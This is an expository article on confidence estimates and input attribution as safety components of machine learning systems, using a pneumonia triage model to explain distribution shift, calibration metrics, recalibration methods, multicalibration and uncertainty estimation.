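# Confidence Estimates and Input Attribution as Safety Components of Machine Learning Systems

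## Why a learning system should report its confidence and the inputs it relies on

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Developers collect past cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those answers. The trained model then produces outputs for new cases whose answers are not yet known. Confidence estimates and input attribution can make this process safer. A confidence estimate gives each output a probability of being correct. Input attribution identifies which parts of the input drove the output.

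Confidence estimates and input attribution both address the failure in which a model meets data unlike its training data, gives a wrong answer, and gives no sign that anything is wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a case some of them had seen firsthand, in which a speech recognition system trained on clean recordings transcribes noisy ones badly, yet often reports high confidence in the wrong words. They also imagine a medical classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for a human to check. People also do badly with unfamiliar material, so the main problem is that the model gives no warning. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a model under changed conditions to perform well often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

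The change in conditions is usually called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The US National Academies' study *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces it to three causes. The training data may have missed some of the conditions the system was designed for. Developers may have trained on simulations, often because real examples of rare and dangerous events are scarce. Or the mix of cases may change. Training tends to achieve a low average error by doing worse on rare cases, so the error rate rises if those cases become common. This can happen when an imaging system moves from a university hospital to one that mainly treats veterans or rural patients.

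### A triage model for pneumonia patients

Suppose three hospitals build a model that sends each pneumonia patient home, to a ward or to intensive care. Its input has three parts, called input features: the patient's age, blood oxygen saturation, and a code for the hospital. (In an image model, an input feature might be a region of pixels, and in a language model, a passage of text.) The model learns from 10,000 past patients and the level of care each turned out to need.

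A woman of 31 arrives at Hospital 1 with an oxygen saturation of 84%, which is dangerously low. The model outputs "home" with 97% confidence, but she needs intensive care. The training records include 600 patients under 40. All of them had a saturation above 93%, and 582 recovered at home. Nothing in the data contradicted a rule that young patients go home, so the model learned that rule. The 97% accurately describes those 600 patients, but it doesn't apply to her because none of them had a saturation as low as hers.

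A 72-year-old man at Hospital 3 has an oxygen saturation of 83%, and the model correctly predicts with 90% confidence that he needs intensive care. But it relied only on the hospital code. Hospital 3 receives the severe cases from the whole region, and 90% of its pneumonia patients in the records needed intensive care, so the model would have given the same output with the same confidence for a patient there with a saturation of 97%. The hospital code is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably in use.

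The second patient's case is awkward because the model's 90% confidence was well calibrated. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is correct, so 80% of the outputs it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. (The next section covers how to measure and repair calibration.) A model that outputs "intensive care, 90%" for everyone at Hospital 3 is calibrated as long as 90% of them need intensive care. Suppose the hospital then opens an ordinary emergency department, and the share falls to 30%. The model's confidence stays at 90% while its accuracy drops to 30%. A doctor who had looked only at confidence would have had no warning, but could have seen the problem months earlier from an accurate attribution, which would have shown that the model relied on the hospital code and gave no weight to blood oxygen.

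The young woman, by contrast, needed a confidence estimate that fell because the model's training data included no one like her. An attribution would have listed her age, which is medically sensible to consider, and might even have reassured the doctor.

Low confidence can also have different causes. Suppose two 70-year-old patients at Hospital 1 both have an oxygen saturation of 91%. The model receives identical inputs for them, but one recovers at home and the other needs intensive care. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, and another million records with the same three features would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it, as records of a few dozen young patients with low oxygen would have done here. A confidence of 60% might reflect either kind. The doctor would want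 to know which, because an ambiguous case calls for another test or closer observation, while an unfamiliar one calls for setting the model's answer aside.

### Where the proposal comes from

The pairing of these two components goes back to one line on a slide by Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Mallah spoke at a machine learning conference in Sestri Levante, Italy, in spring 2016. CSER's *dali 2016* (2016), a programme page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, lists his 25-minute talk as "The Landscape of AI Safety/Beneficence Research". His slides, dated 1 April, list "Feature identification, Pervasive confidence quantification" under online distribution shift, which is shift that a system meets while it is running. They give no further detail, probably because the talk had to survey a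 whole field in so little time.

A fuller version followed in January 2017, when Mallah finished a long written survey, the Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017). The ideas appear there under other names. Under "non-Bayesian confidence estimation", Mallah writes that most machine learning methods are bad at identifying ambiguity: some do not represent it at all, and others are poorly calibrated even when their overall accuracy is high. The entry on "Bayesian feature selection" covers finding the right features for modelling uncertainty. (Bayesian methods keep a probability for each possible explanation and revise it as data arrive.) Mallah links the two ideas by proposing that a system should identify features that may matter but for which it has little or no data, so that it can deal with the ambiguity before it causes trouble. For the triage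 model, low blood oxygen among the young is such a gap, and a system that could find it could also request those records.

The meaning of "feature identification" on the slide is somewhat uncertain. The 2017 entry is about choosing features for an uncertainty estimate. Showing a person which inputs drove a particular output is a different task, and the survey covers the interpretability of black boxes separately, under monitoring. Reading the slide as a call for attribution is therefore an interpretation. It is a natural one, because nobody can judge whether a model has the right features without finding out which ones it uses.

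### Noticing what the training data leave open

Mallah's survey places both entries under a problem called inductive ambiguity identification, and borrows heavily there from *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They ask how to train a system to detect and report cases where the training data leave the correct answer badly underdetermined. They illustrate the problem with an old parable in which the US army builds a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network works suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, and it has been sorting the pictures by brightness.

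Taylor and colleagues draw a more useful lesson from this story than the usual warning about foolish machines. A training procedure will find the simplest boundary that separates the data, so the classifier's reliance on brightness was predictable. They want a classifier that can detect that its training data contains no Soviet tanks under cloud and query the user about how to label one.

Taylor and colleagues consider several ways for a system to identify ambiguity about which inputs matter. A Bayesian classifier could include a variable, L, for how much light levels matter to the answer. While the data do not determine L, the classifier is automatically less certain about every picture whose label depends on it. A triage model could include a similar variable for the hospital code. They concede that having the right variable is hard in practice. Ordinary neural networks do not identify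 such ambiguities by default and tend to be overconfident.

Another route is "Knows What It Knows" learning, or KWIK. A KWIK learner keeps every hypothesis that still fits the data and gives an answer only when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs a special symbol, ⊥, and a person supplies the label. Leave noise aside and suppose that the triage system holds two rules:

- Patients under 40 go home, whatever their blood oxygen.
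- Patients with a saturation below 88% go to intensive care, whatever their age.

Both rules fit the records equally well, because the records contain no young patient with low oxygen. When the woman of 31 arrives, the rules give different answers, so the system outputs ⊥ and a doctor decides. The doctor's decision eliminates the rule about age. Each time the system asks a doctor, it eliminates at least one wrong rule, so a system that starts with N rules, one of them correct, asks at most N − 1 questions and never makes a mistake. Taylor and colleagues want guarantees of this kind. They don't consider a method that is right 95% of the time good enough, because a single error could be very harmful in the settings they have in mind.

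However, efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple families of hypotheses, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few dimensions, and not for anything like a modern neural network. The guarantee also requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. If the correct rule for pneumonia is missing from the list, the surviving rules can all agree on a wrong answer, and the system does not output ⊥. A later variant relaxes this requirement, but even for linear rules the number of labels it needs from people may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

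Another weakness of standard active learning, in which a system chooses the examples that people label, is that it usually assumes the cases in use resemble those in training. Taylor and colleagues point out that deployment itself can break this assumption, for instance if the Soviets hear about the classifier and start disguising their tanks. Similarly, a doctor who learns that code 3 gets a patient an intensive care bed might start typing 3.

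### Safety as the reduction of risk and of ignorance

Kush Varshney of IBM reached a similar position from safety engineering. Varshney presented "Engineering Safety in Machine Learning" in February 2016, two months before Mallah's talk, and *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) sets out the argument at length. It starts from a definition that engineers already used for other systems, in which safety means reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. An unwanted outcome is a harm if its cost exceeds some threshold. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities are known. The paper defines epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that someone could in principle obtain, which leaves the probabilities partly or wholly unknown. Some decision theorists would object that probabilities can capture all uncertainty, which would make epistemic uncertainty part of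 risk. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this view but keep the distinction.

The definition matters because standard training handles only one of the two terms. Write h for the model, X for the inputs, Y for the true answer and L for the loss, a number that says how bad an error is. The risk is the expected loss:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has the true distribution of X and Y. Training minimises the average over m recorded cases instead:

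R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Varshney and Alemzadeh find three reasons why that average does not establish safety. First, the recorded cases may come from a different distribution from the one in use. Second, even if the distribution is the same, the cases may leave large regions empty, where the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the method's built-in preference for some rules over others. Third, the mathematics that ties the average to the true risk concerns large numbers, while a particular hospital treats a limited number of patients, each of whom gets one outcome. The triage model shows how little the second problem can affect the average. If five young patients with low oxygen had been among the 10,000 records, misclassifying all five would have added 0.05 percentage points to the error rate.

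For the same reason, distance from the decision boundary can be a poor measure of confidence. Many classifiers treat a case as uncertain if it lies near this boundary, where the output changes from one answer to another. This is reasonable where data are plentiful, because the boundary runs through the region where the two kinds of case overlap. Where there are no data, the boundary's position depends on the method used, and distance from it means very little. The woman of 31 is nine years from the boundary at 40, so a classifier of this kind would treat her case as confident. Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend always sending rare combinations of features to a person, whatever the model's score. A system that acts within milliseconds has no time for this and needs an automatic fallback, similar to the dead man's switch that stops a train when the driver no longer responds.

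They also sort safety measures into four traditional kinds, two of which closely match confidence estimates and input attribution. "Safe fail" covers devices such as the electrical fuse, which leave a system safe when it stops working. The machine learning version is a model that declines to answer when it cannot do so confidently, which requires a reliable confidence estimate. "Inherently safe design" means leaving the hazard out altogether, as with an airship that contains no hydrogen. In machine learning, this means finding and excluding features that have no causal connection with the outcome. The hospital code is a good candidate.

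But Varshney and Alemzadeh want models that a person can read directly, which counts against attribution as most people practise it. They argue that an explanation produced afterwards for a complex model does not qualify as inherently safe design, because it is not the rule that makes the predictions. If they are right, an attribution for a neural network is at best evidence about the model, and someone has to check how good that evidence is.

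One IBM project used both measures to predict which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on decision trees that could be read as a list of rules. By reading the rules, they found predictive features that came from contract terms obliging staff of acquired companies to stay for a fixed period, a pattern that would not hold in future. The data could also contain an employee unlike any other, such as one in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, and such cases were inspected manually. Varshney and Alemzadeh offer the project as an illustration and do not count the errors it avoided, so it shows that the two measures can be used together but not how much they help.

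They also don't think every system needs this. A company that places web advertisements can train on billions of examples and test on millions of clicks, and a bad advertisement rarely hurts anyone. Their case for reducing epistemic uncertainty applies where errors do serious harm, which tends to be where data are scarce.

### The same aims in 2025

Machine learning components still need to report their confidence because they are not accurate enough by safety engineers' standards. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies committee, as saying people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97% accuracy, while a safety-critical system should err about once in a billion times. If a component can't reach that level, the rest of the system has to compensate, and it can only do so if the component signals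 when it is uncertain. For example, a self-driving car can slow down and take more pictures when its vision component reports high uncertainty.

The committee's research agenda lists the two parts of Mallah's line as separate items. The National Academies call for confidence to be calibrated against the data a system meets after deployment, which is what went wrong at Hospital 3, and for general methods of representing uncertainty about complicated outputs such as the shape of a tumour. They also want scalable ways to show which features or image regions an output was based on. They compare the existing tools to debuggers, useful for finding spurious correlations but labour-intensive.

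*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends tracing a model's behaviour to specific input features, both to diagnose errors and to settle who is accountable for them, but warns that current tools for doing so are often unreliable. Max Tegmark, Sören Mindermann and three others coordinated the writing after a conference with participants from 11 countries, and Mallah was among the contributors.

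## Measuring and correcting a model's stated confidence

A classifier is a model that picks one answer from a fixed list. It first computes a raw score for each answer, known as a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. Suppose the triage model gives a patient logits of 3 for "home", 1 for "ward" and 0 for "intensive care". Most neural networks convert such scores with a formula called softmax, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total. With K possible answers, the probability of answer k is

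p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The three powers here are 20.1, 2.7 and 1, so the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The model outputs "home" with 84% confidence.

Softmax guarantees only that the numbers are positive and add up to 1, which would be true even if the logits were random. Whether a confidence of 84% means that 84% of such patients recover at home depends on training. Developers usually train classifiers to minimise the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) notes that with unlimited data, the model with the lowest possible log loss would be perfectly calibrated. With limited data, a model that already classifies its training cases correctly can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident about them. If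 the patient above did recover at home, doubling all three logits would raise the confidence from 84% to 98% and cut the loss from 0.17 to 0.02 without changing the answer. A large network can do this for nearly every training patient. It then gives similarly high confidence for new patients, although it is wrong about more of them.

### Scoring confidence against outcomes

To check calibration, developers need predictions on labelled cases that the model did not train on. Suppose the hospitals have 1,000 of them, and the model used only three levels of confidence:

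| Confidence | Predictions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 400 | 260 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The most common summary of such a table is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each group. For n predictions in M groups, where group m contains n_m of them,

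ECE = (n₁/n) × |acc₁ − conf₁| + … + (n_M/n) × |acc_M − conf_M|

The triage model's ECE is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.05, so its confidence is off by five percentage points on average. Real models rarely give the same confidence twice, so developers divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, called bins, and treat the predictions in each bin as a group.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome o, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

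Brier score = (1/n) × [(c₁ − o₁)² + … + (cₙ − oₙ)²]

A correct prediction at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The three groups add 51, 92 and 72, which makes 215 in total and a Brier score of 0.215. Lower is better, but the number is hard to interpret alone. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + base-rate term

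- Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Despite its name, a low value is good. Here it is 0.3 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.004.
- Resolution is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which is 68%. It is high if the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Here it is 0.3 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.03² + 0.3 × 0.08² = 0.0066.
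- The base-rate term depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176.

The three terms give a Brier score of 0.004 − 0.0066 + 0.2176 = 0.215. The split is exact when all predictions in a group have the same confidence. Correcting the confidence levels to 0.80, 0.65 and 0.60 would remove the reliability term but lower the Brier score only to 0.211. The model's larger weakness is its low resolution, since even its most confident answers are wrong a fifth of the time.

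A model's confidence can also be perfectly calibrated but useless. If the triage model gave every answer a confidence of 68%, its ECE would be zero, because 68% of its answers are correct, but a doctor would learn nothing about which patients to check. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.215 to 0.2176, so the Brier score correctly ranks this version below the original, while ECE ranks it above.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being correct and the model reports confidence c. The expected score is 0.8 × (1 − c)² + 0.2 × c², which simplifies to 0.16 + (c − 0.8)² and is lowest at c = 0.8. Without the squares, the expected score would be 0.8 − 0.6c, which is lowest at c = 1, so the model would do best by reporting 100%. The log loss is also a proper scoring rule,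 but it penalizes confident mistakes much more harshly.

### Correcting confidence after training

Developers can often correct a network's calibration without retraining it. They collect a calibration set of labelled cases that the network has not seen and use it to fit a small function that adjusts the network's scores. The three best-known functions differ mainly in flexibility.

Temperature scaling fits a single number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularised it for neural networks. The steps are:

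1. Run the network on the calibration set and save the logits.
2. Divide all the logits by a positive number T, the temperature, before applying softmax.
3. Choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on the calibration set, and use it for every later case.

For the patient with logits of 3, 1 and 0, a temperature of 2 gives logits of 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence in "home" falls from 84% to 63%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead. Dividing by a positive number can't change which logit is largest, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

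They also show that the search for T is easy, because the loss has a single minimum as long as the calibration set contains at least one misclassified case. If it contains none, lowering the temperature always reduces the loss, and the fitted model ends up 100% confident in every prediction. This could easily happen at a small hospital with 30 calibration cases. Mattei and Loureiro suggest keeping the temperature at or above 1, so that scaling can never make a model more confident.

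Platt scaling is older and applies to questions with two answers. From the logit z it computes

new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

and fits both a and b by minimising the log loss on the calibration set. The network again stays fixed. If a is positive, the ranking of cases from least to most confident stays the same too, but b can push a case across the 50% line and so change the answer.

The triage example shows what b adds. We treat whether the model's answer is correct as the yes-or-no question and convert each confidence back into a logit. Fitting a and b to the 1,000 predictions gives about 0.55 and 0.17, which turn confidences of 90%, 70% and 60% into 80%, 65% and 60%, matching the observed accuracies. Temperature scaling, which has no b, would do best with a temperature of about 1.5 in a two-answer version of the problem, giving 81%, 64% and 57%. This fixes most of the overconfidence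 in the 90% group but makes the 60% group, which was already well calibrated, underconfident.

Isotonic regression requires only that a higher original confidence never leads to a lower corrected one, and it assumes no particular curve. The procedure sorts the calibration cases by confidence. Whenever a group is less accurate than the group with the next lower confidence, it merges the two, until accuracy never falls as confidence rises. Each group's accuracy then becomes its corrected confidence. The triage groups are already in order, so the method returns their accuracies of 80%, 65% and 60%. If only 220 of the 400 predictions at 0.7 had been right, their accuracy of 55% would be below the next group's 60%, so the two groups would merge and all 700 cases would get a confidence of 57%.

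Isotonic regression can correct any pattern of errors in a model's stated confidence, as long as answers given with higher confidence are correct at least as often as those given with lower confidence. It needs more data than temperature scaling because it estimates many values instead of one. When there are more than two possible answers, developers usually apply it to each answer separately, which can change the answer the model gives.

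### How well calibrated neural networks are

Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that the neural networks of the time were badly overconfident. A 110-layer ResNet that sorted photographs into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%. LeNet, a five-layer network designed in 1998, was less accurate on the same task but had an ECE of only 4.9%. On most of their image and text datasets, ECE was between 4% and 10%. Calibration got worse as they made networks deeper or wider, and when they used less weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small. In one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the network's probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by log loss.

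Temperature scaling reduced the large ResNet's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and finding the temperature took a fraction of a second. Isotonic regression reduced the original ECE to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, a more general method that fits a separate weight for every pair of categories, increased the original ECE to 25.5%. It had to fit about 10,000 parameters using only 5,000 images.

These results are for networks from 2017. In 2021, Minderer and colleagues tested 180 image models and found that several of the most accurate were also among the best calibrated. The leading families were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, which do not use convolution, the sliding local filters that ResNet relies on. More training data did not explain the difference. For one ResNet design, the ECE after temperature scaling stayed at 0.0185 when the pretraining data increased from 1.3 million to 300 million images.

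Newer models can instead be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found this in three recent image models, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ordinary test images. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of the images correctly but had an expected calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for a Vision Transformer with 81.8% accuracy. Temperature scaling reduced these errors to 0.016 and 0.021 respectively. Correcting underconfidence requires a temperature below 1, which Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard for small calibration sets would have ruled out.

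Hekler and colleagues also retrained several of these designs on four sets of medical images, including chest X-rays for pneumonia, and the ranking changed. Convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers on all four. Flexible methods such as a form of isotonic regression had beaten temperature scaling on ordinary photographs, but temperature scaling was more dependable on the medical images. A hospital therefore can't infer much about its own model's calibration from published results on photographs. It also can't assume that a correction will last, because all these methods rely on new cases resembling the calibration set. The next section covers what happens when they don't.

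### Why measurements of calibration disagree

These ECE figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of images. The choice of bins can bias the measured ECE in either direction.

Wide bins hide overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the other half 70%, and 80% of each half are correct. A single bin has an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 80%, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If the two halves fall in separate bins, the ECE is 0.10.

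Narrow bins can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated because they may contain too few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated model assigns 80% confidence to its predictions for ten patients, there is a 30% chance that exactly eight are right. Splitting its predictions into bins of ten would produce an ECE of about 0.10 by chance. With 1,000 patients per bin, this falls to about 0.01.

The second effect is smaller for more accurate models, so it can reverse which of two models appears better calibrated. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a family of ResNet models after temperature scaling. Depending on the number of bins, the more accurate models appeared either better or worse calibrated. They recommend considering accuracy and calibration together, and checking the result against the Brier score and log loss, which don't use bins.

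ECE also usually covers only the model's top answer. Suppose the triage model gives "home" 70% and "intensive care" 20%. A doctor may care more about whether the 20% is right, and a low ECE for top answers doesn't show that it is.

ECE can also jump when predictions barely change. For example, if two kinds of patient are equally common, and one always needs intensive care while the other never does, a model that gives both a 50% chance of needing it has an ECE of zero. If the model instead gives them 50.1% and 49.9% respectively, it separates them perfectly, but its ECE rises to almost 0.5 when each value forms its own group. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) sets out an alternative called the distance to calibration, which is how far a model's predictions are from those of the nearest perfectly calibrated model, and shows that a small change in predictions can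 change this distance only by an equally small amount. The distance is awkward to compute, but *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (2026) describes a closely related measure, the smooth calibration error, that a standard optimisation method can calculate. Halving the error in an estimate of this measure takes about four times as many cases.

Even on these measures, a model can score better by making less informative predictions. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every prediction with the average prediction never makes the score worse and often improves it. In their example, patients' true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. A model that always predicts 50% gets an ECE close to zero on a large sample. A model that predicts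 each patient's true probability gets an ECE of at least one third, because no two predictions are equal and each patient becomes a group of one.

Their own measure, the averaged two-bin calibration error, removes this incentive. It splits the predictions at a cut-off between 0 and 1, adds up confidence minus outcome on each side, and sums the squares of the two totals. It then averages the result over all possible cut-offs and divides by n². In the triage example, the summed confidence exceeds the number of correct answers by 30 in the 0.9 group and by 20 in the 0.7 group. A cut-off between 0.7 and 0.9 gives 30² + 20² = 1,300, and any other gives 50² = 2,500. The average is 2,260, so the score is 0.00226, about ten times the score that fully accurate probabilities would be expected to get from chance alone. Chance adds the same expected amount whatever the model predicts, so misreporting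 confidence can't improve the expected score.

This solves the problem for a batch of predictions scored together. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) shows that no measure can be perfectly truthful and also reliably tell calibrated from miscalibrated models when outcomes arrive one at a time and a model can adjust its later predictions to them. Any sound calibration measure must also approach zero for the model that always outputs 68%, because that model is calibrated, so developers still need the Brier score or log loss to find out whether the confidence is informative.

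### Calibration within subgroups

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression use only the model's scores, so patients with the same scores get the same correction. *Operational Calibration* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2019) points out this limitation. Suppose 100 of the 300 triage predictions at 0.9 came from Hospital 3 and only 50 of them were right, while 190 of the 200 from other hospitals were right. Isotonic regression would give all 300 a confidence of 80%, which is correct on average but much too high for Hospital 3 and too low for the others.

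Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires a model to be approximately calibrated within every group on a chosen list. They were mainly concerned with discrimination, such as a lender giving every member of a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. The groups can overlap. A list might include a group for every combination of values of any four attributes, which comes to 77,520 groups if there are 20 yes-or-no attributes.

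Their algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. Take a group and a level of confidence, such as Hospital 3 patients at 80%.
2. Compare the confidence with the observed frequency. If the gap is larger than a tolerance α, shift those predictions by the size of the gap.
3. Repeat for all groups and levels until no gap exceeds α.

Here the algorithm would lower Hospital 3's confidence to 50% and raise the other hospitals' to 95%. Correcting one group can miscalibrate an overlapping group, so the algorithm has to repeat the process. It eventually stops because each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities. In this example, the Brier score falls from 0.211 to 0.1975. This is a bigger improvement than recalibrating the whole population achieved, because splitting the groups improved the resolution.

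Every correction changes which patients share a level of confidence, so the algorithm keeps testing new groups against the same records and may start to make corrections based on chance patterns. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which restrict how much any single record can affect the result.

Multicalibration requires considerable data and computation. The number of labelled cases needed for their guarantee grows only slowly with the number of groups, but halving the tolerance α multiplies it by about 45, and halving the size of the smallest group nearly triples it. The running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, and they show that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. They also prove that multicalibration increases a model's mean squared error by less than 6α. This bound is weak at practical tolerances, since an α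 of 0.05 would allow an increase of 0.3, more than the triage model's entire Brier score. To use the result on new patients, developers also have to save the corrections and apply them in the same order. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) supplies this step, which the original description leaves out.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a method from Meta, asks developers only for the features that matter, such as age and country, rather than a list of groups. The method then trains a series of small decision trees to predict the outcome from these features and the model's current prediction. Wherever the trees can improve on the prediction, it was miscalibrated for some group, and the trees supply the correction. The method repeats this until the log loss on separate validation data stops falling. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

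Meta uses MCGrad in hundreds of models. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. Across more than 120 models on a second platform, it improved ECE for 86% and log loss for 89%. This is good evidence that multicalibration can work at scale and needn't reduce accuracy. But Meta's systems make over a million predictions per second and have far more outcomes to learn from than a group of three hospitals would.

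Complete labels are often scarce. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) develops ways to measure and correct subgroup errors using labels that reveal the right answer only partly or indirectly. Averages can also hide errors that depend on time. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents working through long tasks were overconfident at late stages, but that this did not show when all the stages were pooled.

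No version of multicalibration would have helped the 31-year-old woman with dangerously low blood oxygen. The hospitals could add young patients with low oxygen to the list of groups, but the records contain no such patients, so there is no observed frequency to compare with the model's confidence.

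## Recognising inputs the training data did not cover

A network can be well calibrated on every kind of patient in the hospitals' records and still give the 31-year-old woman a confidence of 97%. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that for a very common type of network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction.

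The proof covers ReLU networks, whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. Because the number of regions is finite, an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters one it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, and the largest one's lead over the others almost always keeps growing. If there are two answers and the lead grows by 1 for every unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at a lead of 1, 88% at 2, 99.3% at 5 and 99.995% at 10. Temperature scaling doesn't help much, because a temperature of 2 halves the lead and the input then reaches the same confidence at twice the distance.

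The theorem doesn't cover the woman's case, because it applies to inputs that can grow without limit and blood oxygen saturation can't exceed 100%. Her age and saturation are also each within the range of the records, and only the combination is new. But Hein and colleagues found high confidence on ordinary images too. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its confidence averaged 95% on new photographs from the same set and 80% on pictures of house numbers, for which all ten answers were wrong.

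The proposed remedy adds noise images to the training data and penalises confident answers to them. It also searches for the variation near each noise image that produces the most confidence, and penalises confident answers to that too. This cut the average confidence on house numbers to 26% without reducing accuracy on the original task, but the average stayed at 76% on photographs of 100 other kinds of object. The remedy worked poorly when the unfamiliar pictures resembled the familiar ones. It may therefore work poorly for the woman of 31, who resembles the hospitals' other young patients in everything except her blood oxygen.

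An attacker can also manipulate a model's confidence. The answer depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on how far that logit exceeds the others. An adversarial input, altered to mislead a model, can therefore raise or lower the confidence without changing the answer. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) classifies adversarial errors separately from those caused by distribution shift, because an adversary deliberately looks for a model's weak points.

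### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

One way to notice an unfamiliar input is to compare several models that all fit the training data. The standard calculation uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

With two possible answers, entropy is 1 bit for a 50:50 prediction and 0 for a certain one. For N models with predictions p₁ to p_N and average prediction p̄,

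- total uncertainty = H(p̄)
- aleatoric part = (1/N) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)]
- epistemic part = total − aleatoric

Suppose the hospitals train four models on the same records to predict the probability that a patient needs intensive care. For a 70-year-old with an oxygen saturation of 91%, all four output 0.5. Their average is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's entropy is also 1 bit, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric.

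For the woman of 31, two models have learned the rule about age and output 0, while two have learned the rule about blood oxygen and output 1. The average is again 0.5, with a total uncertainty of 1 bit. But each model's own prediction has no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole bit is epistemic. The averaged prediction is the same for both patients, so only the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty shows that her case is unfamiliar. Many cases have some of each. If two models output 0.1 and two output 0.9, about 0.47 bits are aleatoric and 0.53 epistemic.

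The result depends on which models go into the calculation. If all four had learned the rule about age, they would all output 0 for the woman, and both parts would be zero.

### Methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty

A deep ensemble is the most direct way to obtain several models. Developers train networks of the same design on the same data, but give each one a different random starting point and order of training cases, then average their probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which describes an ensemble of ten, explains that networks with different starting points reach different solutions, so they tend to disagree where the data do not determine the answer. Ten networks need ten times as much computation to train and run, and ten times as much storage. They can also all make the same mistake; for example, every member of a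 triage ensemble might learn the rule about age, because they all have the same training records and inductive bias.

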